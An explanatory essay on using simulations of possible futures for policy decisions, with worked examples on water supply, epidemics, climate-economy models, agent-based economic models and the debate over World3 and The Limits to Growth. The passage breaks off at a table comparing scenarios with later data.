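# Using Simulations of Possible Futures to Guide Decisions

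## What a simulation of the future is

A simulation of the future is a computer program that starts from a description of the present, repeatedly applies a set of rules to it, and records the result of each step. Governments, companies and researchers use simulations to compare decisions before making them. For example, they run the program with and without a new tax or reservoir and see how the results differ.

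Meteorologists and nuclear physicists ran the first computer simulations just after the Second World War, and economists, ecologists and epidemiologists have since adopted the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives the term a narrow and a broad meaning. In the narrow sense, a simulation is a program that works step by step through an approximation of a mathematical model. In the broad sense, it is the whole study, including choosing the model, coding it, reading the output and using it to draw conclusions about the world. Anyone who commissions a simulation relies on the whole study, because much of what can go wrong lies outside the code. The entry quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who warns that simulation results, unlike simple computations, "are not automatically reliable".

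### A town and its water

Suppose a town of 100,000 people has enough water for 150,000, and its council wants to know when the water will run short. A simulation needs only one rule, which is to multiply the population by one plus the growth rate each year. It repeats this until the population passes 150,000 and counts the years.

At 1% yearly growth the town runs short after about 41 years, at 2% after about 20, and at 3% after about 14. (A formula gives the same answer here. At growth rate g the population after t years is 100,000 × (1 + g)^t, so the shortage comes when (1 + g)^t = 1.5, or t = ln 1.5 / ln(1 + g). Most models that people bother to build have no such shortcut, which is one reason to run them.)

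The growth rate is a parameter, a number the modeller sets before starting. A run is one execution of the program with one growth rate. The compounding rule and the fixed water supply are part of the model's structure, which consists of the things the model contains and the equations or rules that connect them.

Now suppose a new reservoir takes 15 years to plan and build. At 1% growth the council can wait 25 years before starting, at 2% it can wait about five, and at 3% it should have started a year ago. A demographer might reasonably defend any of these rates, so the decision depends on a growth rate that nobody in the town hall knows.

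The model's structure can matter just as much, and it is easier to overlook because nobody enters it as an input. If the town adds 2,000 people every year instead of growing by 2%, the two versions agree exactly in the first year, but the water now lasts 25 years. If growth stays at 2% but each resident uses 1% less water every year as appliances improve, the shortage comes after about 42 years, slightly later than in the original model at 1% growth.

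A scenario is a set of assumptions about conditions the council can't control, such as a drier climate that might leave water for only 130,000. Building the reservoir is a policy, because the council can choose whether to do it. Simulating both climates at all three growth rates takes six runs, and a group of runs studied together is called an ensemble.

| Yearly growth | Years until shortage, water for 150,000 | Years until shortage, water for 130,000 |
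|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | 26 |
| 2% | 20 | 13 |
| 3% | 14 | 9 |

The council still has time to build in half of these runs, but in the rest it should already have started. It could not learn this from the 2% run with today's supply alone.

### Four families of model

Real models differ from the town mostly in how much they include and in their basic unit. System dynamics and integrated assessment models use equations for totals, such as a population or a country's output. Agent-based models and populations of language-model agents simulate individuals and add up the results.

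System dynamics deals with quantities that accumulate. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) defines such a quantity as a stock, a movement that raises or lowers it as a flow, and an effect that influences its own cause as feedback. In the town example, population is a stock, yearly growth is a flow, and the feedback is that a larger population grows by more people. Jay Forrester created the field at MIT in the mid-1950s. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, its first major application was to a General Electric appliance plant where employment went through a three-year cycle. World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, is also a system dynamics model.

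Stave (2003), in *A System dynamics model to facilitate public understanding of water management options*, modelled the Las Vegas water system and found that cutting outdoor use lowers demand far more than cutting indoor use by the same amount. Southern Nevada treats nearly all the water that people use indoors and returns it to the Colorado River system, earning credits to draw more. According to the Southern Nevada Water Authority, this stretches the state's river supply by nearly 70%. Saving water indoors therefore mostly saves water that would have been returned anyway, while water used on lawns is lost. *Evaluating Water Conservation and Reuse Policies Using a Dynamic Water Balance Model* (2013) describes a later model of the same valley that explicitly includes the credits and treats Lake Mead as both the source of drinking water and the place where treated water returns. In models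 like these, the modeller specifies the stocks, the connections and the numbers attached to them, and the computer calculates how the levels change when all the loops operate at once.

An integrated assessment model links a model of the economy to a model of the climate. The best-known is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990 and which the US and other governments have used to put a money value on the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version, which moves in five-year steps. Economic output produces emissions, which build up in the atmosphere and warm the planet, and the warming reduces output. The modellers supply future population, productivity growth, the rate at which the economy gets cleaner without any policy, how much weight to give future people's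 welfare relative to that of people today, and a damage function, which gives the share of output lost at each temperature. They set the loss at 3.1% for 3 °C of warming. Of this, 1.6 points come from published studies, 1 point comes from a study of climate tipping points, and the remaining half point is their own judgement of what the studies leave out.

The computer then searches for the path of saving and emissions cuts with the highest total welfare. Under current policy, the world warms by 3.6 °C by 2100. Along the welfare-maximising path, it warms by 2.6 °C, with emissions in 2050 cut by 39% instead of 10%. The 2.6 °C figure depends as much on the costs and damages that Barrage and Nordhaus assumed as it does on the climate. When they use a damage estimate about three times as large, holding warming to 2 °C also passes the cost–benefit test.

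Agent-based models start from individual people, households or firms. A classic example is Thomas Schelling's segregation model of 1971, which placed squares of two colours on a chessboard and gave each a preference about the colour of its neighbours. Even mild preferences for similar neighbours led to a fully segregated board, although no rule required it. *Agent-based modelling* (Taylor, Coll Besa and Forrester, 2016) explains how modellers apply this method to real places. For a model of cocoa farming in Cameroon, researchers played interview games with farmers and turned the answers into decision rules, with separate rules for poorer and better-off households. They then placed simulated farmers on a map of forest cover in 30-metre squares, and the computer calculated how the farmers' choices affected forest cover, soil fertility and food security. Taylor and his co-authors warn that designing,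 building and analysing such a model can easily take a year or longer.

The same approach scales up to a national economy. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) presents software that can simulate Austria's economy with about 8 million agents, or at a thousandth of that scale with about 8,000. The user supplies parameters, such as the income tax rate, and starting conditions. The code contains the rules of behaviour, including a simple formula that households and firms use to guess the future from the recent past. The computer works out the trades between them each quarter and calculates GDP, inflation and employment from the results. The model exactly reproduces Austria's GDP and the size of each industry in its starting quarter because the modellers fitted it to those figures. The match is therefore not evidence that the model predicts later quarters accurately.

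A population of language-model agents also simulates individuals, but without most of the hand-written rules of behaviour. Suppose the council wants to know how residents would react to a ban on watering lawns. A modeller writes a thousand short descriptions of residents, such as a retired teacher with a large garden or a student in a rented flat, and adds the wording of the proposal. A large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to generate more text, then produces a reply for each resident. In more elaborate versions, the simulated residents also respond to one another's replies, and the modeller decides who hears from whom. The computer generates the residents' behaviour as well as the totals.

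Unlike the others, this last family can't be checked by reading the rules its agents follow. A reviewer can find the rule for a household in the Austrian model's code, but the retired teacher's reply comes from patterns the language model learned in training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that researchers mostly use simulation where they can assume some established causal connections, and often use machine learning where they don't know them. A population of language-model agents is set up like a simulation, but machine learning produces its replies, so only a comparison with real residents can show whether those replies resemble theirs.

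### Three sources of doubt

Any of these models can mislead because a parameter is wrong, the structure is wrong, or chance affects the outcome. It is useful to distinguish these causes because they have different remedies.

Parameter uncertainty means that a number has a true value but nobody knows it, as with the town's growth rate. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, defines it this way and gives the example of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, puts its best estimate at 3 °C and the likely range at 2.5 to 4 °C. DICE uses 3 °C. Better data can narrow such a range, and in the meantime a modeller can run the model across all of it. Cai separately defines scenario uncertainty, which concerns whole paths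 that come from outside the model, such as future world population. Modellers handle it in much the same way, by running the model with several paths.

Varying a model's numbers can't fix a faulty structure. If a model leaves out water-saving appliances, no choice of growth rate will add them. Earlier versions of DICE had this kind of fault. Their equations left out the finding that oceans and land absorb a smaller share of carbon dioxide as emissions mount, and including it in the 2023 version required a new carbon cycle. The shape of the damage function is still in dispute. In DICE-2023, damage rises with the square of temperature, reaching about 12% of output at 6 °C, although Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the curve only up to 4 °C and advise against using it beyond that. Cai cites the economist Martin Weitzman's proposal to add a much steeper term, which would raise the loss at 6 °C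 to half of output. The two curves are hard to tell apart near today's temperatures, so the historical record provides little evidence for choosing between them.

Chance affects the outcome even when the parameters and the structure are right. If a coin toss decides each year whether the town grows by 4% or not at all, average growth is still 2%. The shortage now arrives after 22 years on average, but about one run in ten reaches it by year 16, and roughly one in ten still has enough water after year 28. Modellers deal with this by repeating the run with new random draws, which they call Monte Carlo simulation. Meligrana and colleagues' Austrian example uses eight repeats and plots the average with a band around it. More repeats measure the effect of chance more precisely, but even a million would not help the council find out whether average growth really is 2%.

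Including chance in a simulation sometimes changes the answer, even after averaging. DICE has no random events, so Cai and co-authors built versions in which the climate can tip at random into an irreversible state, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, with a probability that rises with temperature. In a version with five tipping risks that affect one another, the initial monetary value of the harm from an extra tonne of emissions rose nearly eightfold. A planner facing these risks therefore has reason to cut emissions much more than one facing a single known path.

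### Forecasts and projections

A projection calculates what follows from stated assumptions, such as "If the town grows by 2% a year and its supply stays the same, it will run short in about 20 years." That statement stays true even if the town's population falls instead. Without the assumptions, "The town will run short in about 20 years" is a forecast, which events can prove wrong.

Climate scientists have formally defined this distinction. *Projection*, from Switzerland's National Centre for Climate Services, uses the IPCC's 2014 wording, in which projections differ from predictions because they are conditional on assumptions "that may or may not be realized". The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* adds that a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". Calling it that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The water model can't provide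 evidence that 2% growth should be expected, because 2% was one of its inputs.

The same model can produce both forecasts and projections. Economists use the model underlying the Austrian software for short-term forecasts of GDP and inflation, which anyone can check against the official figures when they come out. Meligrana and colleagues describe its record as competitive with standard forecasting models. The DICE results are projections. The 3.6 °C figure assumes that the policy trends of 2023 continue indefinitely. The 2.6 °C figure assumes that every country joins a single harmonised system of carbon prices from 2025, an assumption that Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic. The year 2025 has passed without any such system. That does not make the calculation any less correct, but anyone who now quotes 2.6 °C as the warming to expect is treating a projection as a forecast.

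## Why simulate before deciding, and which questions a simulation can answer

A council that decides without a simulation usually relies on somebody's judgement of what will happen. The case for simulation is that people judge certain kinds of system badly, and that other people can at least find the mistakes in a written model.

### Judgement and feedback

Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, made the best-known argument against relying on intuition. Forrester (1971) argued in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* that societies contain many feedback loops at once, and that experience has trained people to expect behaviour that such systems don't have. He first made this argument to a US congressional subcommittee on urban growth, to explain why government programmes so often disappoint. In *The Next Great Frontier*, he argued more specifically that people understand their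 own decisions well enough but misjudge the combined effect of everyone's decisions, and that the action they take to solve a problem is often what causes it.

A small shop shows the effect. It sells 10 kettles a week, aims to keep 40 in stock, and waits three weeks for deliveries. Each week the manager orders 10 to replace sales, plus or minus whatever would bring the stock back to 40. One busy week cuts the stock to 30, after which sales return to 10 a week and stay there. The manager orders 20, then orders 20 in each of the next two weeks because the stock is still at 30. By week 6 the shop has 60 kettles. The manager stops ordering, and by week 11 the shop has 20. By week 16 it has 80. Sales have been steady since the first week, so the swings come entirely from the ordering rule, even though it looks sensible in any single week. If the manager also counts the kettles already on their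 way, the stock returns to 40 in week 4 and stays there.

Few people would guess 80 from reading the rule, but a ten-line program computes it immediately. The program has to include the delivery delay, because a model of the same shop with instant deliveries would show no swings. Forrester's argument is therefore a reason to distrust intuition, but it does not yet justify trusting any particular model.

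In *Why Model?*, Joshua Epstein (2008), who builds agent-based models, points out that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model. That model is unwritten, its assumptions are hidden, and nobody has worked out its consequences. To critics who ask whether he can validate his model, he suggests replying, "Can you validate yours?" Other people can rerun a written model, compare it with data and change its assumptions to see which ones matter. Epstein doesn't claim that this removes the need for judgement or that prediction is the main purpose, and he lists sixteen other reasons to build a model, such as explaining events and working out which data to collect. He notes that plate tectonics explains earthquakes, although nobody can use it to predict when the next one will come.

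Epstein is right that nobody decides without a model, but his comparison leaves out how people treat the two kinds of model. Colleagues who would argue with a minister's hunch may defer to a chart from a large program. The economist Robert Pindyck has replied to modellers that a bad model can be worse than none.

### Simulating a whole economy

Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist at Oxford, wants to simulate entire economies. In 2009, during the financial crisis, he and Foley complained in *The economy needs agent-based modelling* that governments had two kinds of economic model, neither of which could help. Statistical models fitted to past data work for a few quarters, as long as conditions stay much the same. The equilibrium models used by central banks assumed that people were well informed and rational. To keep the mathematics solvable, these models also left out banks and sub-prime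 mortgages, which were at the centre of the crisis.

An agent-based model avoids the mathematical problem because each household or firm follows a rule, so the computer doesn't have to find everyone's best decision at once. *Quantitative agent-based models* (Farmer, 2025) describes a model of the Washington DC housing market with up to 100,000 simulated households. Farmer's team simulated 1997 to 2010 with the actual interest rates and lending terms, and the model produced a housing bubble that peaked somewhat early and a little too high. When the team kept lending terms as they were in 1997, the bubble almost disappeared, whereas keeping interest rates at their 1997 level only made it smaller. This comparison was only possible in a model, because lenders in the real Washington loosened their terms.

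Several European central banks now use models of this kind to study mortgage rules, and the Bank of Canada uses an agent-based model of the whole economy alongside its conventional ones. Farmer admits that the agents' decision rules are ad hoc and that the work needs large teams (the Washington model had thirteen authors). He also says it is still an open question whether such models can forecast better than mainstream ones. The economist Arnold Kling, writing about Farmer's 2024 book *Making Sense of Chaos*, considers them far from reliable guides for policymakers and advises against staking everything on Farmer's approach.

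### The UK lockdown forecast

Farmer's best evidence comes from the first Covid lockdown. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model*, describe a model of the UK economy that they and Farmer built in March and April 2020. It has 55 industries and moves forward one day at a time. Each industry tries to fill its orders, and produces less if it runs short of workers or essential supplies. Its customers may then run short in turn, and its suppliers lose business. (Farmer concedes that this is hardly an agent-based model, since nobody in it makes real decisions.)

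The team's main innovation was to distinguish essential supplies from the rest. Many such models assume a fixed recipe, in which losing half of any input halves the output. Steelmakers buy from restaurants, presumably for canteens and client lunches, so in those models closing the restaurants would stop the steelworks. The team asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could do without for two months, and let production in its model continue without them.

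On 21 May 2020 the team forecast that UK GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than in the last quarter of 2019. The official estimate, published in August, was 22.1%. The Bank of England had forecast a fall of about 30%. The median forecast of other institutions was a fall of 16.6% from the first quarter of 2020. According to early estimates, GDP had already fallen 2% by then, so their forecast was equivalent to a fall of about 18% from the last quarter of 2019.

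This is a very good result, although the quarter was more than half over when the forecast came out. To see how much of it was luck, the team reran the model in *In and out of lockdown* (2021) with 30 combinations of assumptions, pairing six estimates of how much labour the lockdown would remove with five versions of how far industries depend on their inputs. Most combinations missed total output by up to about 10 percentage points in either direction. Two, which combined the heaviest labour losses with the fixed recipe, had the economy shrinking by about half. The accurate forecast therefore depended on choosing a good pair of assumptions. The labour estimate that worked best was not designed around the UK, and Pichler and colleagues think it did well because it captured many firms that closed without being ordered to.

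The model was much less accurate for individual industries than for the total. The original forecast was off by 13.5 points for the average industry. Even the version the team preferred afterwards put car making at about 63% of its normal level, when it actually fell to just over 20%, and air transport at around 50%, when it actually fell to 3%. But the model also got some results right that were far from obvious, such as the June recovery of cement and similar materials, which followed from the recovery of construction, their main customer.

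In *Validating a dynamic input-output model for the propagation of supply and demand*, Alleman, Schoors and Baetens (2023) applied the same model to Belgium. The model tracked GDP, revenue and employment well but exaggerated how much firms would cut their orders from one another. The survey of essential inputs again improved its accuracy. These results support the model's structure, but they aren't a second successful forecast, because the researchers took the size of the shocks from data collected during the pandemic and tuned other settings to 115 economic time series.

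According to Farmer, the team also advised the UK government to keep open the industries that supply other industries and to close those that deal directly with customers, and the government did so. The forecast's accuracy is only weak evidence that this advice was right, because the forecast could be checked only against the path Britain took. Some simulations of other paths had surprising results of the kind Forrester warned about. Reopening just a few industries could lower total output, because the reopened firms competed for scarce supplies from industries that were still closed.

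### Simulating everything

The largest proposals go beyond one country's economy. The Living Earth Simulator, part of a European project called FuturICT, was meant to model economies, societies, climate and other physical processes across the planet. FuturICT entered a European Union competition that offered winners about €1 billion over ten years. In 2013 the EU chose research on graphene and the human brain instead, and nobody built the simulator.

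Purdue University's Synthetic Environment for Analysis and Simulations (SEAS) began as a tool for corporate strategy, and the US military then adopted it. By 2007 it could simulate up to 62 countries. Its models of Iraq and Afghanistan each had about five million nodes, which stood for things such as hospitals, pipelines and people, but a model that large can still be wrong. Its designers hoped to turn it into a model of the real world that would run continuously and update itself from current events. The military mostly used it for war games, including one in 2006 about Baghdad in 2015.

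Farmer plans to build a model of the world economy that represents every company individually, according to INET Oxford, his research institute. His team started with energy. A press profile, *Economics has failed on the climate crisis*, described a model, then still in development, of 30,000 energy companies and their 160,000 rigs, power stations and other assets. In *World simulation*, GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, expects linking local and global models to take about 25 years. It says the case for all-embracing digital twins (detailed simulations of real places) is "yet to be proven".

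In *Knowledge Twins*, published in September 2026, Geoff Mulgan, a former British government strategist, argues that every ministry should maintain a public account of what it believes causes what in its field. The account would combine research evidence, current data, models and practitioners' experience, and government language models would help assemble it. This is close to Epstein's argument applied to a whole government. Ministries already act on beliefs about cause and effect, and Mulgan wants them to write those beliefs down where citizens can examine them. The proposal is too new to have results to judge.

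Mulgan would start by asking what people need to know. He cites a 2015 Dutch exercise that collected 11,700 questions for science from the public and grouped them into 140. Anyone commissioning a simulation should also start with what people need to know, but with far fewer questions.

### Models that predict and models that explore

In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), RAND Corporation researcher Steven Bankes imagines American generals ordering a combat simulation that includes everything that might affect a battle. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs. Operators have time to run only a few cases, and nobody can explain the results. The project eventually becomes too unwieldy and fails, and work begins on its successor.

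Bankes points out that engineers have had great success with very large programs, written with primitive tools, that simulate airflow and nuclear explosions, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. Engineers can check those programs against experiments. Nobody can check a combat model this way, because a world war can't be repeated as an experiment. Adding detail to an unchecked model only makes it look more realistic.

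*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) distinguishes two uses of models. Some models consolidate what people know about a system into a substitute for it. Analysts can use such a model to predict, provided it has passed tests against the real system. Where no adequate test exists, they can still use a model to explore assumptions. Each run is then a projection from one set of assumptions, and the analyst compares many runs, preferably from several different models. The result is an argument that a reader can follow without trusting the program, such as "this policy fails even under the assumptions that favour it most". Robust decision making, a later method for choosing policies, grew out of this idea.

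Bankes blamed most of the trouble with policy models on people who built an exploratory model and then read its output as a prediction. His alternative also has a weakness, because analysts can only explore the assumptions they think of. But it gives them a legitimate way to use a model they can't test, and others at the time had similar ideas. One modest use listed in James Hodges's *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991) is keeping track of a large amount of data and giving people a reason to improve it.

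### Four uses, one decision

People who commission simulations generally want to predict an outcome, compare policies, explore what could happen or rehearse a response. A single decision can call for all four, and each needs different evidence.

Suppose the town of 100,000 people faces a new infectious disease, has 40 hospital beds to spare, and must decide whether to close its schools. In the simplest textbook model, people are susceptible, infected or immune, and everyone mixes evenly. The key parameter is R, the number of people whom each case infects at the start. Assume that one in a hundred of those infected at any time needs a bed, and that closed schools stay closed until the epidemic ends. Nobody knows how much closing them would reduce transmission, so the table tries 5% and 20%. (The largest share of people infected at once is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, and closing schools multiplies R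 by 0.95 or 0.8.)

| R with schools open | Beds needed at the peak, schools open | Schools closed, transmission down 5% | Schools closed, transmission down 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 63 | 50 | 15 |
| 1.7 | 100 | 84 | 39 |
| 2.0 | 153 | 136 | 81 |

**Predicting.** The hospital wants to know how many beds it will need. With schools open, the answer is 63 or 153, depending on R, so a prediction needs a good estimate of R for this disease in this town. It also needs a record of earlier forecasts, made before the outcomes were known, to show how large the errors usually are. Early in an epidemic, the town is unlikely to have either. *Negotiating a Future that is not like the Past* (Elsenbroich and Badham, 2022) describes a Covid model that helped planners in North East England estimate demand for hospital beds. Users adjusted how active the simulated people were until admissions in the model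 resembled the real ones, then ran the model forward. Elsenbroich and Badham don't call the results predictions, because different causes can produce the same admissions curve and only some of those causes will continue. They prefer the term "justified stories", meaning futures that fit the evidence but are not necessarily what we should expect.

**Comparing.** The council wants to know whether closing schools is better than leaving them open. Closing them lowers the peak in every row, so the council can learn the direction of the effect without knowing R. Comparisons are often easier than predictions because an error that affects both runs alike may leave their order unchanged. The size of the benefit depends heavily on whether closure cuts transmission by 5% or 20%, and the modeller typed in both numbers. Evidence for them has to come from outside the model, for example from earlier closures,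 school holidays, or surveys of whom children meet outside class. The English model has the same limit. Its rules assume that less contact means less transmission, so running it can't show that this is true. The council must also count the harms of closure, such as lost teaching and nurses staying home with their own children. If the model counts only hospital beds, closing schools will always look better.

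**Exploring.** The council asks under what conditions closing schools would keep demand within 40 beds. In this model, closure has to cut transmission by about 9% if R is 1.5, about 20% if it is 1.7, and about 32% if it is 2. If no specialist believes that closing schools can achieve 32%, the council can conclude, without knowing R, that it needs a further measure ready in case R is 2. Exploring requires defensible ranges instead of single values, and rival versions of the model, such as one in which children spend the closure with their grandparents and infect them. It doesn't produce probabilities. Demand exceeds 40 beds in seven of the table's nine cases, but this doesn't mean the chance of running out is 78%, because nobody has shown that the nine cases are equally likely.

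In a **rehearsal**, officials receive simulated admissions day by day and have to act on them. They might discover that schools need a week's notice, or that two departments each think the other has the power to close them. The epidemic only has to be plausible and demanding, but the reporting delays, legal powers and staff numbers must match the real ones, or the officials will practise for a system they don't have. The US military tested SEAS in an exercise of this kind in 2004 and liked that players had to deal with the results of their choices, which doesn't happen in a tabletop discussion. A rehearsal can go well with a model that would be useless for forecasting, so its success is not evidence that the model's predictions are accurate.

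### When to leave it unbuilt

A simulation is worth paying for only if some result it might plausibly produce would change the decision. The council can save the money if the law obliges it to close schools above a certain number of cases, if every plausible run favours the same choice, or if it has already made up its mind. In the last case, the model would only provide what Bankes calls a "scientific costume" for a view people already hold.

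A simulation can also take too long. Even with existing models of natural disasters to draw on, the UK lockdown team needed about two months. A council with a week to decide can use something as small as the table above. If a measure is cheap and easy to reverse, such as staggered start times, the council can try it in a few schools and watch what happens.

Often a decision is hard because one fact is missing. If the choice depends mainly on whether children would stay at home during a closure, a larger simulation won't help, because someone would have to supply that fact as an input. The council would do better to ask a few hundred parents by phone.

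## Choosing what the model contains

World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), shows how much a result can depend on what a model contains. A team at MIT built it with Forrester's methods for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about humanity's long-term prospects. In most of its twelve scenarios, the world economy grows for decades and then collapses. Nordhaus (1992), a fierce critic of the book, attributed its popularity to worries about population growth, pollution and, after 1973, rising oil prices. Critics mostly disputed the model's structure, because when they connected the same quantities differently, they got a different future.

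### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 treats the whole world as one place and follows five main quantities: population, capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Capital means machines and buildings, including schools and hospitals. Two feedback loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, and more factories produce more output, part of which becomes new factories.

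The other loops mostly slow growth. If population rises and nothing else changes, there is less food per person and more people die. A food shortage also draws investment out of industry and into farming. Pollution shortens lives and cuts harvests. Richer people want fewer children, although World3 delays this effect by a generation or two. As resources run down, industry needs more capital to extract each tonne, which leaves less for producing everything else.

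That last loop causes the collapse in the "standard run", which assumes that people keep behaving much as they did from 1900 to 1970. Population rises from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion over those years, roughly as it did in reality. In 1970 about 95% of the resources are still in the ground, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. But use keeps growing, and the remaining ore gets harder to reach.

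An example with invented numbers shows why output then falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the world has 100 machines, five wear out each year, and every ten machines in factories build one new machine a year. When mining needs ten machines, the other 90 build nine, and the stock grows by four. When mining needs 50, the other 50 build five, just enough to replace the worn-out ones. When it needs 70, the stock shrinks by two a year. A smaller industry uses less ore, but the ore it uses isn't replaced, so mining needs an ever larger share of the remaining machines.

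Farms and hospitals depend on industry for fertiliser, fuel and equipment, so they decline next. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, and then falls as food and health care run short. Delays like this one turn a slowdown into an overshoot. Population can keep growing for as long as 70 years after families become small enough to end the growth eventually.

The MIT team then relaxed one limit after another to see whether technology could prevent the collapse.

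| Changes to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also recycling, which cuts the need for new resources to a quarter | Pollution |
| Also pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
| Also twice the yield per hectare | Pollution, because industry grows fourfold |
| Also perfect birth control | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution together |

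Holding population constant from 1975 didn't prevent the collapse either, because industry then grew faster and used up the resources. Only runs that deliberately limited both population and industry avoided the collapse.

The team concluded that feedback loops determine whether a system grows, oscillates or collapses, while the numbers mostly affect when this happens, so it guessed some of the numbers. For instance, nobody knew how global pollution affects life expectancy. The team tried several curves, found that the overall pattern stayed the same, and chose one in which ten times the pollution barely shortens life expectancy and a hundred times shortens it greatly.

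### One-off gains and steady progress

The most careful reply came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex. In *Models of Doom*, Cole, Freeman and colleagues (1973) changed World3's assumptions so that technical progress and the discovery of resources continued year after year, and the simulated collapse no longer occurred.

It is easy to underrate the difference between an improvement that happens once and one that continues. Take the 250-year supply from the standard run, and suppose industrial output grows by 4% a year. (If use grows at rate g and the stock would last S years at today's use, it runs out after ln(1 + gS)/g years.)

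| Assumption | Years until the resource runs out |
|---|---|
| 250-year supply, no progress | 60 |
| Supply doubled once | 76 |
| Supply doubled, and need per unit of output cut once to a quarter | 110 |
| Original supply, need per unit falls 2% every year | 90 |
| Original supply, need per unit falls 5% every year | Never |

The third row is the MIT team's recycling assumption, which the team called more optimistic than realistic. It makes the resource go eight times as far but delays running out by only 50 years. A steady improvement of 5% a year removes the limit altogether, because annual use then keeps shrinking and never adds up to more than 100 years' worth at the starting rate.

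Judging whether progress can continue like that takes evidence from outside the model. The MIT team had some evidence that each further improvement costs more than the last. Removing all the organic waste from a sugar plant's water cost 100 times as much as removing 30% of it. In one American city, increasing the cut in sulphur dioxide from 42% to 48%, along with a slightly larger cut in soot and dust, raised the projected cost from $7.5 million to $26 million. But these costs were based on the equipment available at the time, which the Sussex group expected to improve.

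The modellers later made a partial concession to the critics. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) reports that the 2004 edition of *Limits to Growth* has a scenario in which technology improves by 4% a year. The rising cost of that technology eventually causes a decline, but not a collapse. The Sussex group was therefore right that the collapse depended on how the model treated progress, although assuming endless free progress is no safer than assuming none.

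### Missing data and missing prices

William Nordhaus, who later built the climate model DICE, made a different criticism in his 1973 paper "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He was mainly criticizing *World Dynamics*, Forrester's book about the simpler model from which World3 grew, but his objections also applied to World3. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), the master's thesis on which Herrington's article is based, quotes his complaint that no relationship in the model was "drawn from actual data or empirical studies".

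In *The debate on World dynamics* (1974), Forrester, Low and Mass replied that they had used data to choose the model's numbers, although they had not statistically fitted the whole model to past data. They also objected that Nordhaus judged equations one at a time and ignored the feedback between them. Bardi makes the same defence in *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011).

Nordhaus's sentence is too strong as a description of World3. The MIT team based its curve for resource use on steel consumption in rich and poor countries, and its curve for family size on surveys and national birth rates. Even these data compare different countries at one time, which is weak evidence of how a single country will change as it gets richer. The team had hardly any data on pollution, which helps to end growth in four of the six runs in the first table. The defence that feedback matters more than single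 equations doesn't help much here, because feedback loops are made of those equations.

Nordhaus and other economists also objected that World3 has no working price system. In a real economy, when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers then use less of it, recycle it or switch to something else, and mining companies look harder for new deposits. World3 includes the increasing effort needed to extract resources but not these responses, so its industry keeps demanding resources as before until it can't sustain that effort.

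One such loop can change the result for the town from the first section, which runs short of water after about 20 years at 2% growth. Suppose the council starts raising the price of water once the town uses 90% of its supply, which happens in year 15. If each resident responds by using 1% less every year, the shortage comes in about year 26. If each uses 2% less every year, it never comes. But if residents take six years to respond, the shortage comes before they save any water.

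Adding prices to a model doesn't settle the argument by itself. The economists still had to show that prices work fast enough, and the MIT team had to show that delays are long enough to stop them from working. The answer probably differs between resources and pollution. Oil and copper have owners who charge more when supplies are tight, and by about 1990 fossil fuels had turned out to be more plentiful than the standard run assumed. Jørgen Randers, one of the book's authors, accepted this and came to expect pollution, especially greenhouse gases, to end growth instead. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so polluting it is free unless governments charge for it. Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, argued in 1973 that pollution would bring more regulation and higher taxes. Herrington answers with OECD research showing that taxes still don't cover the social costs of pollution.

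The ecologist Paul Ehrlich lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon that five commodities would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990. People often cite the bet against *The Limits to Growth*, but none of the book's authors took part and World3 doesn't simulate individual commodities. Branderhorst adds that Ehrlich would have won over some other decades.

### Modes of behaviour, not dates

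The modellers generally replied that they had never tried to predict when anything would happen. They wanted to show the world's "behavior modes", broad patterns such as steady growth, oscillation, or overshoot and collapse. They left the vertical scales off their graphs, made the time axis vague on purpose, and wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction".

This is a good answer to some critics. Every turning point in the book's graphs comes after 2000, although a popular story claims it predicted that the world would run out of resources by 1990. The same answer applies to part of a technical complaint from 1976, when Vermeulen and de Jongh found that small changes to some parameters altered World3's results considerably. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, later repeated their changes and found that the overshoot and collapse remained.

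It doesn't answer the Sussex group, which had changed the mode as well as the date. The book also claims more than its disclaimers suggest. It concludes that without a major change in the system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This is a projection in the terms used earlier, because it is conditional, but few readers would gather from "certainly" that it depends on a disputed assumption about technology. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) describes World3 as a model of ideas, and says its makers presented it, and their critics attacked it, as if it were predictive. *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975), a RAND critique, likewise concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated its usefulness for policy.

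### What fifty years of data can settle

Turner compared three of the 1972 scenarios with real data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and the standard run fitted best each time. Herrington's later comparison gives less clear support for a coming collapse than Turner's results seem to give.

Herrington used the 2004 version of World3 and ten variables, including population, food, pollution and industrial output. She counted how often each of four scenarios came closest to the data, and gave credit to every scenario in a tie.

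| Scenario | What happens in it | Times closest |
|---|---|---|
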